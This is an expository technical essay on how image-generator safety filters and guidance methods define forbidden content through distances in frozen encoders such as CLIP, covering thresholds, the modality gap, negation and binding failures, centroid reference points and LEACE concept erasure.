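# Safety objectives defined by distances in a frozen embedding model

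## Defining a forbidden region with a pretrained encoder

Developers of text-to-image generators, which turn written prompts into pictures, want to block certain kinds of picture, such as nudity or gore. To enforce a ban automatically, they have to define it in a form that software can check. One common method uses a neural network to convert each picture into a list of several hundred numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The developers then mark part of that space as off limits. They usually use a network that somebody else trained for general purposes and leave it unchanged.

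The safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released to the public in 2022, is a simple example. Before the user sees a generated image, the filter runs it through CLIP, a network from OpenAI, which outputs a vector of 768 numbers. The filter compares this vector with a stored one that CLIP produced earlier from the word "nude". If their similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1, is above 0.19, the user gets a black image instead. The full filter has 17 such stored vectors, each with its own threshold. The developers had not documented this, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, reconstructed it from the source code.

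### Embeddings and how CLIP learns them

CLIP serves here as an *encoder*: a function φ that takes an input, in this case an image, and returns a vector, the input's *embedding*. The encoder is *frozen* if its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed during the safety work. The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

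which is the cosine of the angle between them. It ignores their lengths. Two vectors in the same direction score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0.

A cosine of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees, so the filter blocks pictures whose embeddings are almost perpendicular to the embedding of "nude". This standard for similarity looks far too loose unless one considers how OpenAI trained the network.

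CLIP is really a pair of encoders, φ_img for images and φ_txt for text, whose outputs live in the same space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million pairs of images and texts. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the cosine of every image with every caption. That makes N² values, of which N belong to true pairs and N² − N to mismatches. Half of the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

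$$L_{\text{img}\to\text{txt}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\varphi_{\text{img}}(x_j),\varphi_{\text{txt}}(p_j))/T\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\big(\cos(\varphi_{\text{img}}(x_j),\varphi_{\text{txt}}(p_k))/T\big)}.$$

Here x_j is an image, p_j is its caption, and T is a learned temperature. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for x_j among the N captions in the batch. The other half of the loss is the same with images and captions swapped, and the full loss averages the two. Training therefore raises the cosine of true pairs relative to mismatched pairs in the same batch.

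The contrastive loss depends only on the differences between cosines in a batch, because a constant added to every cosine cancels between numerator and denominator. True pairs at 0.25 with mismatches at 0.15 give the same loss as true pairs at 0.9 with mismatches at 0.8. At T = 0.01, a lead of only 0.05 in cosine multiplies the odds in favour of a caption by e⁵, or about 148. A cut-off as low as 0.19 can therefore be sensible. Choosing a threshold requires looking at the scores a particular encoder gives, because theிdefinition of cosine similarity doesn't determine one.

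The encoder's training loss rewards matching pictures with captions and has no term for harm. An attribute of a picture therefore affects its embedding to the extent that it helps with this matching.

### The general form

Whatever the encoder and the concept, the rule in the Stable Diffusion example has this shape: an input x counts as forbidden when

$$s(\varphi(x),R)>\tau.$$

R = {r₁, …, r_m} is a set of *reference points*, fixed vectors that stand for forbidden (and sometimes permitted) concepts. The score s measures how close the embedding is to them, and τ is the threshold. The *forbidden region* is the set of all inputs that satisfy the inequality. Leaving aside some refinements, an input x is in the forbidden region of Stable Diffusion's filter if cos(φ(x), r_i) > τ_i for at least one i.

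The forbidden region has a simple shape in the embedding space. A single reference point and a cosine threshold define a cone around the reference vector, and several reference points define several cones, which may overlap. But the developers care about the pictures themselves, and the set of pictures whose embeddings fall in a cone can be irregular, depending on the encoder.

The formula leaves the encoder, the reference points, the score and its threshold unspecified, and designers choose them quite differently. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (Sakurai, Yan and Xu, 2026) uses the same version of CLIP as the Stable Diffusion filter but averages its patch vectors to get the embedding, so the same weights give a different φ. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) keeps CLIP frozen because retraining it would take too many resources, then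 adds a small trainable network on top to reshape the space for safety. The resulting embedding is therefore partly trained for safety, although CLIP itself is unchanged.

The reference points vary more. Sakurai and colleagues ban nudity with the embedding of the single word "nudity". To ban a particular painter's style, they tried the phrase "a painting in the style of" followed by the painter's name, but found that the name alone worked better, so designers also have to choose the wording of a reference point, which they do by trial. *Espresso* (Das, Duddu and colleagues, 2024) pairs each unacceptable concept with an acceptable one and measures where an image falls along the line between the two. *Disciplined Diffusion* compares a prompt with whole sets of benign and harmful concepts. Other designers average many examples into one vector, a centroid.

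A threshold has to suit the scale of the scores it is applied to. A baseline in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) uses SigLIP 2, a later image-and-text encoder, with five descriptions for each category that a safety regulation covers. It applies a softmax, a function that turns a list of similarities into shares adding up to 1, and flags an image when the best score for any of these categories exceeds both 0.6 and the score of a neutral category. This 0.6 and Stable Diffusion's 0.19 are on different scales, so the larger number does not show that the baseline is more lenient.

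### How the generator works, and where the region can act

What remains open is the means of enforcement: what the system does with the score. The options depend on how the generator makes a picture. Stable Diffusion and many other current generators are *diffusion models*. As Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe them, such models start from a process that gradually turns data into noise, and learn another that runs the opposite way. For a clean image x₀ and random noise ε, the noisy version at time t is

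$$x_t=\alpha_t x_0+\sigma_t\varepsilon,$$

where α_t shrinks and σ_t grows as t increases. A network ε_θ learns to predict the noise ε from x_t. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise, runs the network, removes some of the predicted noise, and repeats, typically for a few dozen steps. Coarse structure comes first and detail later.

Rearranging the equation gives an estimate of the finished picture at any step along the way:

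$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sigma_t\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\alpha_t}.$$

Early estimates lack fine detail but already contain the overall layout. They matter for safety because an encoder such as CLIP is meant for clean images, and the estimate gives it something it can usefully embed while there is still time to intervene. (Stable Diffusion runs the whole process on a compressed code for the picture, so a decoder must first turn the estimate into pixels. Some newer generators predict a velocity instead of the noise; a similar formula gives their clean estimate.)

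The symbol c stands for the *text conditioning*, the set of vectors that a text encoder produces from the prompt. The denoising network receives these vectors at every step. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this text encoder also comes from CLIP, so the same family of encoders may both guide the generator and measure whether the result is acceptable.

To tie the picture more closely to its conditioning, most systems add *classifier-free guidance*, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they blank out the condition for a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. During sampling they combine the two predictions:

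$$\tilde{\varepsilon}=(1+w)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-w\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t).$$

The same formula, with the time t omitted for brevity, can be written as ε_θ(x_t) + (1+w)[ε_θ(x_t,c) − ε_θ(x_t)]. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes to the prediction, and the sampler amplifies it by a factor of 1 + w. At w = 0 there is no amplification; a larger w increases fidelity but reduces variety. In Stable Diffusion software, "guidance scale" usually means 1 + w, and 7.5 is a common setting. Reversing the sign of the difference pushes the image *away* from a condition, and several safety methods start from this idea.

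A developer with a forbidden region in hand can now use it in four ways.

A *filter* scores the finished picture, or the prompt, and withholds whatever falls in the region. The generator itself stays as it was.

*Guidance* acts during sampling by scoring the estimate x̂₀ and correcting the steps that follow. For example, to avoid violent images, *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) computes the CLIP similarity between x̂₀ and a text about violence, then shifts the prompt's vectors c to lower this similarity.

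Embedding distances can also be used earlier, as a *training reward*. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) has the generator produce images during training and uses reinforcement learning to update its weights so that high-scoring images become more likely. The reward is the similarity between image and prompt in a CLIP-style space, but if the prompt is unsafe, its vector is first moved towards descriptions of safe content.

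*Concept erasure* changes the generator's weights, or the prompt embeddings it receives, so that it no longer produces the concept. *SHIFT* (2026) reviews methods that include fine-tuning against a frozen copy of the model, redirecting the concept to a neutral one, and directly editing the layers that take in the prompt. Concept erasure often uses no threshold. The concept's vectors mark what to remove or overwrite, and the forbidden region is only implicit.

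### Why designers choose this form, and what they assume

A ban of this kind is quick to write. To forbid Mickey Mouse as well as nudity, Sakurai and colleagues add the embedding of "Mickey Mouse" to their list. Banning a single word can greatly reduce the unwanted content. On P4D, a set of prompts that attackers optimised to elicit nudity, a separate nudity detector flagged 72.8% of the images from unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 5.4% of those generated with the method at its stronger setting.

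Without a pretrained encoder, defining a forbidden region usually means collecting labelled examples and training a model. Das and colleagues prefer CLIP to specialised classifiers because it already covers a broad range of concepts, whereas a specialised classifier needs a lot of data for each new one. The method of Kumar and colleagues needs neither matched pairs of safe and unsafe images nor a separately trained reward model. Na and colleagues point out that what people consider safe varies with culture and individual sensitivity, which makes retraining a model for every new standard unattractive.

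Then there are gradients. Both the encoder and the cosine are differentiable, so a computer can work out which small change to an image, or to the prompt's vectors, would lower the score fastest. Sakurai and colleagues minimise

$$L=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\ \cos(\varphi(\hat{x}_0),r_k)-\tau\big).$$

This loss and its gradient are zero outside the region, so the method doesn't change a picture that is already there. If the picture is inside the region, the gradient gives a direction for moving it out, which a list of banned words cannot do.

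Ho and Salimans observe that an older technique, which steers sampling with the gradient of an image classifier, can amount to an adversarial attack on that classifier. It can change the classifier's output without changing the image as intended. Using a frozen encoder instead of the classifier seems to carry the same risk.

Rando and colleagues explain the assumption behind the Stable Diffusion filter: because CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions, the embedding of "nudity" should lie close to the embeddings of nude pictures. A safety objective needs the stronger assumption that things close together in the encoder are alike in the respect that matters for harm. Two pictures can resemble each other in many respects that have no bearing on harm, such as their setting, their style or the people in them.

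How much a designer must assume about the similarity score depends on how the forbidden region is enforced. A filter only needs harmful pictures to fall on one side of τ and harmless ones on the other. Guidance and training rewards need a fall in similarity to mean a fall in harm, because an optimiser lowers the score whether or not harm falls with it. Even a perfect ranking may not be enough. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Na and colleagues steered samples with a safety function that ordered every point correctly but had the wrong shape. Applying it directly to the data pulled the samples away from the true distribution of safe outcomes. The distortion was smaller when they steered through the conditioning vector.

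There is some direct evidence for the assumption, at least for text. *Keep It CALM* (2026) takes 30 terms for each unsafe category, uses them to build a subspace meant to capture unsafety in general, and removes that subspace from the embeddings of other words. Unsafe terms changed more than ordinary vocabulary or harmless terms close to sensitive topics, and the pattern held across three text encoders, two of them of the CLIP type. So the geometry carries information about harm. But the comparison is between groups of words, and individual words may not follow the pattern. Sakurai and colleagues say that their method inherits CLIP's ambiguity, so it can miss nudity that a prompt requests indirectly and, at stronger settings, can remove harmless attributes.

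## What distance in the embedding space measures

CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, so a high similarity score between a picture and a text means roughly that the text would caption the picture better than most texts would. The threshold for a high score depends partly on whether the two inputs are both pictures, both texts, or one of each.

### The narrow cone

Each of CLIP's two encoders, one for images and one for text, places its embeddings in a narrow cone around a common direction, so even unrelated pictures usually have a cosine well above 0. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions, by comparison, are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine near 0. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured the cosines for 5,000 photographs and captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The average was 0.47 across all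 pairs of photographs and 0.51 across all pairs of captions, and the lowest values were 0.05 and 0.01.

Liang and colleagues also found the cone in untrained networks with random weights, where the cosines were even higher, averaging 0.99 for a ResNet, an older type of image network. Random noise in place of photographs produced a cone too. Their explanation is that the nonlinear steps between layers tend to shrink the angle between any two vectors that pass through. A good part of a raw cosine can therefore come from the network's design, whatever the two inputs show.

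A simple model makes the effect easier to see. Suppose every embedding is a unit vector of the form

$$v=a\,m+b\,u,\qquad a^2+b^2=1,$$

where m is a unit vector that all inputs share and u is a unit vector, perpendicular to m, that carries what is particular to this input. The cosine of two embeddings is then

$$\cos(v_1,v_2)=a^2+b^2\,(u_1\cdot u_2).$$

If the two inputs have nothing in common, u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular and the cosine is a². With a² = 0.5, two unrelated inputs score 0.5, and subtracting the shared part a·m from both vectors lowers their cosine to 0. Two closely related inputs with u₁·u₂ = 0.6 have a raw cosine of 0.8, so the raw scores for unrelated and closely related inputs differ by only 0.3. A raw score of 0.6 corresponds to a cosine of only 0.2 once the shared part is subtracted.

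The value 0.5 is realistic. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2025) found that the ratio of the length of the average embedding to the typical spread around it is 0.94 for images and 1.03 for texts. In the model above, these ratios correspond to a² of about 0.47 and 0.51, which are also the average cosines that Liang and colleagues measured.

### The gap between images and texts

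The image embeddings and the text embeddings lie in cones that point in different directions. Liang and colleagues found that the average image embedding and the average text embedding were 0.82 apart. This separation is called the *modality gap*. It is clear enough that Levi and Gilboa could tell every COCO photograph from every COCO caption using two of the 512 coordinates.

These figures are enough to work out what a picture and an unrelated caption typically score. Write μ_I and μ_T for the two averages. The average cosine between a random picture and a random caption is μ_I·μ_T, and the squared length of each average is close to the average cosine within its own group. So

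$$0.82^2\approx 0.47+0.51-2\,\mu_I\cdot\mu_T,$$

which gives μ_I·μ_T ≈ 0.15. True pairs do not score much higher. *Modest-Align* (2025) computed CLIP's scores for the image–caption pairs in four widely used datasets and found them concentrated around 30. CLIP's learned temperature multiplies cosines by 100, so this is a cosine of about 0.30.

Stable Diffusion's filter uses a threshold of 0.19 for "nude", which lies between the score of a random image and text and the score of a matching pair. This comparison is rough because the filter uses a larger CLIP than the one behind most of these figures. The same threshold would not work in a filter that compares prompts with forbidden words, because two unrelated captions average 0.51 and the filter would block nearly everything. Replacing the text reference point with an example image would cause the same problem, because unrelated images average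 0.47.

The numbers also don't carry over from one encoder to another. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that the gap mostly narrows as either encoder grows, but widens slightly at the largest sizes.

Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. Liang and colleagues think that two networks with different random starting weights begin with their embeddings in different cones, and that the contrastive loss then keeps them apart. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, simulated training without the factors that earlier researchers had blamed, and the gap was still there at the end. They conclude that contrastive training creates it. On either account, a safety filter needs separate scales for image-to-text, text-to-text and image-to-image scores.

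### Two shifted ellipsoids, and conformity

Levi and Gilboa explain both the cone and the gap by the geometry of CLIP's vectors before the usual rescaling to length one. Once their average is subtracted, the image vectors have nearly equal lengths, with a mean of 7.59 and a variance of 0.19, so they form a thin shell. The shell is a tilted ellipsoid because some coordinates vary much more than others and many vary together. The text vectors form a second such shell. Neither shell is centred on the origin, so each looks like a cone from there, and because their centres differ, there is a gap between them.

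Levi and Gilboa suggest that training leaves the shells off-centre because some captions fit more than one picture. A batch may contain several photographs of people at a beach, and the loss treats the caption of one as wrong for all the others. An embedding near the average is moderately similar to everything, which limits the penalty when this happens. When they moved the image shell towards the origin, the loss fell for pictures that CLIP had matched correctly and rose for those it had matched wrongly. The total loss was lowest close to where training had left the shell.

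If this is right, common subjects should lie near the average and rare ones far from it. To test the idea, Levi and Gilboa define the *conformity* of an item as its average cosine with all other items in a set:

$$C(v)=\frac{1}{|S|-1}\sum_{w\in S,\;w\neq v}\cos(v,w).$$

Computing the conformity of an embedding v directly requires comparing it with every other item. The cosine between v and the average vector is a good substitute, and its correlation with conformity on COCO is 0.9998. Pictures with high conformity showed ordinary scenes that could be almost anywhere, while those with low conformity showed distinctive people or objects.

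Conformity affects a filter that uses images as reference points. In the model above, suppose a² is 0.6 for a commonplace picture, 0.4 for an unusual one, and 0.5 for the reference image. If neither picture is related to the reference, their scores are √0.6·√0.5 ≈ 0.55 and √0.4·√0.5 ≈ 0.45. Being commonplace is enough to put the first picture 0.1 closer to the threshold.

### What centring does

*Centring* means subtracting the average embedding μ before comparing. For an item v and a reference point r from the same encoder,

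$$(v-\mu)\cdot(r-\mu)=v\cdot r-\mu\cdot r-\mu\cdot v+\|\mu\|^2.$$

The term μ·r is larger for reference points near the average, which is one reason different reference points need different thresholds. The term μ·v reflects the item's conformity. Centring removes both terms from the raw score v·r. When the item is an image and the reference is a text, each must be centred using its own average.

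However, centring depends on the sample used to compute the average, and everyday photographs may not represent the output of an image generator well. Centring also leaves much of the gap between image and text embeddings in place. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) found that a method based on the means preserved retrieval well but did not merge the image and text distributions. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that earlier attempts to narrow the gap after training sometimes made the encoder worse at its tasks. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that no single remedy suits every task.

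Centring changes only the scale of the scores. It cannot add distinctions that are missing from the embedding, and several of these matter for safety.

### Negation

The text "a kitchen with no toaster" mentions a toaster, and CLIP tends to match it with kitchens that have one. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, built a benchmark, NegBench, to measure this. In one task, a model is given a picture and four descriptions, which differ in what they affirm and deny, and has to choose the true one. The best CLIP model scored 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. On photographs from another collection, VOC2007, CLIP got 82% right when the true description was affirmative and 3% when it was a negation.

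Three per cent is far worse than guessing. CLIP tends to choose a sentence such as "this image does not include a dog" when there *is* a dog, because the word "dog" matches the picture and "not" has little effect. Increasing model size from 86 million to 632 million parameters brought no improvement. Alhamoud and colleagues also tested two medical encoders on chest X-rays, and their accuracy fell by 15.8% and 33.2% when the options contained a negation.

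In a safety objective, the phrase "no nudity" is a bad reference point for permitted content because its embedding probably lies close to that of "nudity". A better reference point describes what the picture shows, for example "a person in a winter coat".

Later methods handle negation considerably better, some without changing the encoder. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the inner layers of CLIP's text encoder, and it distinguished captions from their negations with at least 99% accuracy. The encoder therefore represents negation, but this has little effect on the final cosine. Shifting the inner layers' activations along the direction the classifier found raised the share of correct first results in an image search from 44.9% to 54.3%, as judged by another AI model.

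Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, report a larger gain. They split a description such as "a kitchen with no toaster" into "a kitchen" and "toaster", score the two separately with frozen CLIP, and count strong evidence of a toaster against the description. On NegBench's COCO questions, this raised one version of CLIP from 24.8% to 82.4%. That result depends on having the competing descriptions, because the method uses the objects they mention to judge how strong the evidence is. A filter that scores one picture against a fixed list has no such competitors unless the designer supplies them. The method also detects only objects, and detecting a skier does not help to decide whether the skier is "not looking at the camera".

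Retraining the encoder on negated captions also helps, but the size of the gain depends on the test. Alhamoud and colleagues used it to raise CLIP's score on the COCO questions from 39.2% to 54.4%. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) exceeds 99% on an older test, CC-Neg. An earlier model, CoN-CLIP, does slightly better on CC-Neg, but Sammani and colleagues found that it answered negated searches with irrelevant pictures. Alhamoud and colleagues criticise CC-Neg for its rigid sentence templates, so CoN-CLIP's near-perfect score is little evidence of how well it handles negation in ordinary language.

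### Which attribute belongs to which object

"A red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog" contain the same words. Telling them apart requires *binding*, or tracking which attribute goes with which object. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that no encoder of this type can bind attributes to objects while also representing plain content correctly. They ask where an ideal encoder would have to put each vector, regardless of how it was trained.

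Their argument goes as follows. A picture of a car and a dog should be close to both "car" and "dog" and far from everything else. The best place for it is midway between the two, so its embedding is their sum, rescaled to length one. Making the car red should shift its embedding only slightly, towards the text vector for "red". A red car is then (1−δ)·car + p·red, where δ and p are small numbers, and a blue dog is (1−δ)·dog + q·blue. Adding them gives

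$$(1-\delta)(\text{car}+\text{dog})+p\cdot\text{red}+q\cdot\text{blue}.$$

When the vectors for the objects and their colors are added together, "a blue car and a red dog" gets exactly the same vector as "a red car and a blue dog". Kang and colleagues give similar arguments for spatial relations and negation. If "no dog" has to be further from "dog" than any other text is, its vector must be the exact opposite of the vector for "dog". But then "no dog" and "no cat" are as far apart as "dog" and "cat", even though the two negated phrases are true of nearly all the same pictures.

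Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, disputes that an encoder cannot meet the conditions for both content and binding. Lo restates these conditions precisely and shows that some arrangement of vectors satisfies them all. The questionable step in the original argument is treating a picture's embedding as the sum of its objects' embeddings. An encoder need not put the picture exactly midway between its objects to rank them above absent ones, and small departures from the midpoint can record which colour goes with which object.

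Lo blames training incentives instead. Binding lowers an encoder's loss only when a batch contains two captions that pair the same words differently, which almost never happens in web data. Lo proves that ignoring pairing raises a scorer's loss by at most (π + π′)·log 2, plus an exponentially small term. Here π is the rate at which training deliberately includes swapped captions, and π′ is the rate at which captions with the same words appear in the same batch by chance.

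An experiment supports Lo's side. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, trained small CLIP-style encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes with up to two objects. When there were 125,000 possible objects, encoders trained on 30% of them scored below chance on unseen objects, while encoders trained on 40% scored almost perfectly. All the encoders used an ordinary cosine score.

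Anyone who works with a frozen, publicly available encoder still has to live with the failure. In Lo's measurements, the version of CLIP called L/14 places a two-object caption and its swapped counterpart 0.29 apart on average, which is a cosine of about 0.96. Kang and colleagues tested a smaller version, B/16, on several benchmarks:

| What the benchmark tests | Chance | CLIP B/16 | With dense maps |
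|---|---|---|---|
| Binding, synthetic shapes (CLEVR-bind) | 25.0% | 20.2% | 39.9% |
| Binding, photographs (VG attribution) | 50.0% | 61.8% | 68.1% |
| Spatial relations (WhatsUp) | 25.0% | 30.5% | 63.7% |
| Spatial relations and location (COCO) | 50.0% | 48.9% | 72.4% |
| Negation (NegBench, COCO) | 25.0% | 41.5% | 48.6% |

Their remedy, shown in the last column, keeps CLIP frozen but compares every word of the text with every patch of the picture, and a small trained network turns the resulting grid into a score. Much of the missing information is evidently still in the encoder. Uselis and colleagues found the same for the final image embedding, where a trained linear classifier could identify which combinations of colour and shape were present with 96% accuracy. Plain distances did much worse in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026), where cosine, nearest neighbours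 and a local projection on CLIP's image embeddings all scored near or below chance on a binding test. A designer who needs these distinctions should therefore expect to train something on top of the encoder, which loses some of the convenience of specifying a ban in one word.

Many harms depend on how the people and objects in a picture relate to each other. A gun in a display case and a gun held to someone's head involve much the same objects, as do a man attacking a police officer and an officer attacking a man. An encoder that represents relations poorly can encode "gun", "person" and "police" and still place the permitted and forbidden pictures close together.

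### Context

An image's embedding partly reflects medical purpose, because captions mention things like examination rooms and surgical gloves. But Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's embedding of a two-object scene is close to a sum of one vector per object. In one image set, such sums accounted for 84% of the variance. If the same holds for a clinical photograph, the clinic adds its own component without removing the one for the naked body, so the picture can still score high against "nude". A second reference point for clinical scenes might help, but it would also make it easier for pornography set in a clinic to pass.

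Consent is a harder case because the same photograph of a naked adult may be acceptable if the person agreed to its publication and seriously harmful if they did not. The encoder's output depends only on the pixels, so the vector is the same in both cases, and no threshold, reference point or retrained encoder can separate them. The system would need information from outside the picture, such as who is in it and what they agreed to.

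## Reducing a concept to a single centroid

Even an encoder that represents the relevant differences well needs good reference points. The simplest way to derive one from a collection of pictures is to average their embeddings into a centroid. Averaging takes little compute and cancels accidental details, such as the lighting in one photograph or the furniture in another. But it also merges the concept's *modes*, the distinct clusters in which its examples occur. Violence, for example, includes gunfights, riots and bloodshed, which look quite different from each other.

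### What a centroid score computes

Suppose the designer has n harmful examples with embeddings v₁, …, v_n, all rescaled to length one. Their centroid is μ = (v₁ + … + v_n)/n. For a new input with unit embedding x,

$$\cos(x,\mu)=\frac{x\cdot\mu}{\|\mu\|}=\frac{1}{\|\mu\|}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(x,v_i).$$

Because the factor 1/‖μ‖ is the same for every input, ranking inputs by similarity to the centroid gives the same order as ranking them by average similarity to all the examples.

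Scoring inputs against a single centroid can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose picture A has a cosine of 0.9 with a tenth of the examples and 0.3 with the rest, while picture B has a cosine of 0.5 with every example. The averages are 0.36 for A and 0.5 for B, so B scores higher, even though only A closely resembles any of the known harmful pictures. Scoring each picture by its nearest example would give 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B.

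The length of the centroid shows how much variation the averaging has discarded. The average squared distance from the examples to their centroid is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|v_i-\mu\|^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|v_i\|^2-\|\mu\|^2=1-\|\mu\|^2.$$

If all the examples coincide, the centroid μ has length 1 and the loss is 0. If they point in many directions, μ is short and the loss is close to 1. A cosine score ignores the length of μ, so a designer has to check the length separately.

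With CLIP, the centroid's length ‖μ‖ should be compared with a baseline. Unrelated photographs have an average cosine of about 0.47, so even the centroid of a random collection has a length of about 0.69. Centring the embeddings first makes the length more informative. It still measures only the amount of variation, so a single diffuse cloud can have the same ‖μ‖ as two tight clusters far apart.

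### Concepts with several modes

The effect of separate clusters is easiest to see in an idealised case. Let a concept have K equally common modes, whose examples sit exactly at K perpendicular unit vectors e₁, …, e_K. Then

$$\mu=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}e_k,\qquad \|\mu\|=\frac{1}{\sqrt K},\qquad \cos(e_k,\mu)=\frac{1}{\sqrt K}.$$

Every harmful item has a cosine of 0.71 with the centroid when there are K = 2 modes, and only 0.25 when K = 16. The equal blend of all the modes, (e₁ + … + e_K)/√K, has the highest possible score, 1, but no example lies there. A picture with that embedding may be harmless, and possibly no real picture has it.

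At K = 16, an item that matches one mode perfectly and has a cosine of 0 to the other 15 scores 0.25, so the threshold has to be below 0.25 to catch it. An input with a cosine of 0.0625 to each of the 16 modes has the same average similarity and also scores 0.25, so the filter would have to block both or neither.

When some modes have fewer examples than others, the centroid represents those modes less well. If 90% of the examples show bloodshed and 10% show riots, and the two are perpendicular, the centroid has a cosine of 0.99 with bloodshed and 0.11 with riots. The centroid therefore depends on which examples the designer happened to collect.

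CLIP embeddings lie in a narrow cone, which further weakens the contrast between harmful and unrelated items. Suppose the part shared by all embeddings accounts for half of each one's squared length, and the 16 modes are perpendicular only in the remainder. A harmful item then scores 0.73 against the centroid, and a completely unrelated picture scores 0.69. With a separate reference point for each mode, the harmful item's highest score would be 1 and the unrelated picture's would be 0.5.

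These examples are deliberately extreme. If a concept's embeddings form one compact cluster, the centroid is in the middle of it and the discarded variation is mostly noise.

### A harmful centroid and a safe one

A designer can also average a set of safe examples and forbid whatever is closer to the harmful centroid h than to the safe centroid s. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Strike Back*, use such a rule to decide which words a text generator should revise. In the inequality ‖x − h‖² < ‖x − s‖², the term ‖x‖² appears on both sides and cancels. What remains can be rearranged to

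$$\Big(x-\frac{h+s}{2}\Big)\cdot(h-s)>0.$$

The points closer to one centroid than to the other lie on one side of a flat boundary, which passes through the midpoint between the centroids at right angles to the line joining them. The boundary depends only on the averages of the two sets of examples, however intricate those sets are.

Suppose along some direction in the embedding space the safe pictures sit at 0, while 60% of the harmful ones sit at 0.5 and 40% at −0.5. The harmful centroid is at 0.1 and the boundary at 0.05. The rule catches the larger harmful cluster and misses the smaller one, so its coverage is 60%. If the two harmful clusters are equally large, the safe and harmful centroids are both at 0 and there is no boundary. The harmful and safe pictures are still perfectly separable, since every harmful one is 0.5 away from 0.

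### When the averages coincide

The last case is an instance of a general theorem. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, consider a linear predictor, which multiplies an embedding X by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant b. They prove that no such predictor of a label Z does better than the best constant guess if and only if every class has the same average embedding:

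$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=i]=\mathbb{E}[X]\quad\text{for every class } i.$$

"Better" here means a lower expected loss for any loss function that is convex in the prediction, such as cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Convexity means that the loss at an average of several predictions is at most the average of their losses.

One half of the proof replaces every embedding with the average embedding of its class. A linear predictor's output for that average is the average of its outputs for the class, so the replacement cannot raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. If all the class averages are equal, the replacement gives every input the same embedding and therefore the same prediction, so the original predictor was no better than a constant one.

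The other half of the argument starts from the best constant predictor under cross-entropy, where the weights are zero. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights at that point is proportional to the difference between the class averages. Unless that difference is zero, some small change in the weights lowers the loss.

The theorem does not cover every way of using a linear score. In the example with equal harmful clusters at 0.5 and −0.5, a cut at 0.25 catches half the harmful pictures and no safe ones. Training a linear classifier with cross-entropy would not find this cut, because its optimal weights are zero. To find it, a designer has to target one of the clusters. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about ranking, that equal averages do not make every linear score uninformative.

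Belrose and colleagues use the theorem to remove a concept from embeddings. Their method, also called LEACE, makes the class averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X]).$$

In this formula, W is a *whitening* matrix, which rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions. W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P projects onto the directions that correlate with the concept after whitening. A yes-or-no concept has at most one such direction, so LEACE removes at most one dimension.

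### How much the averages leave behind

Researchers can use LEACE to test how much of a concept an encoder represents in ways that the averages don't capture. They first make the averages equal, then train a new classifier to recover the concept.

He and colleagues did this with photographs of faces, labelled with attributes such as smiling, and four frozen image encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random picture with the attribute above a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the theorem implies, and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new pictures. A small neural network still scored between 0.863 and 0.903 on new pictures, depending on the encoder.

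Facial attributes are only a stand-in for harm. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) comes closer by removing gender, sycophancy or the safety of a response from the internal representations of 13 language models. After LEACE, a nonlinear classifier still predicted these concepts more than 18 percentage points better, on average, than always guessing the most common class. Also removing the largest differences in covariance (how the examples spread around their averages) reduced this margin to about 9 points. Linear methods were sufficient for sycophancy, however, so a difference of averages can capture some concepts.

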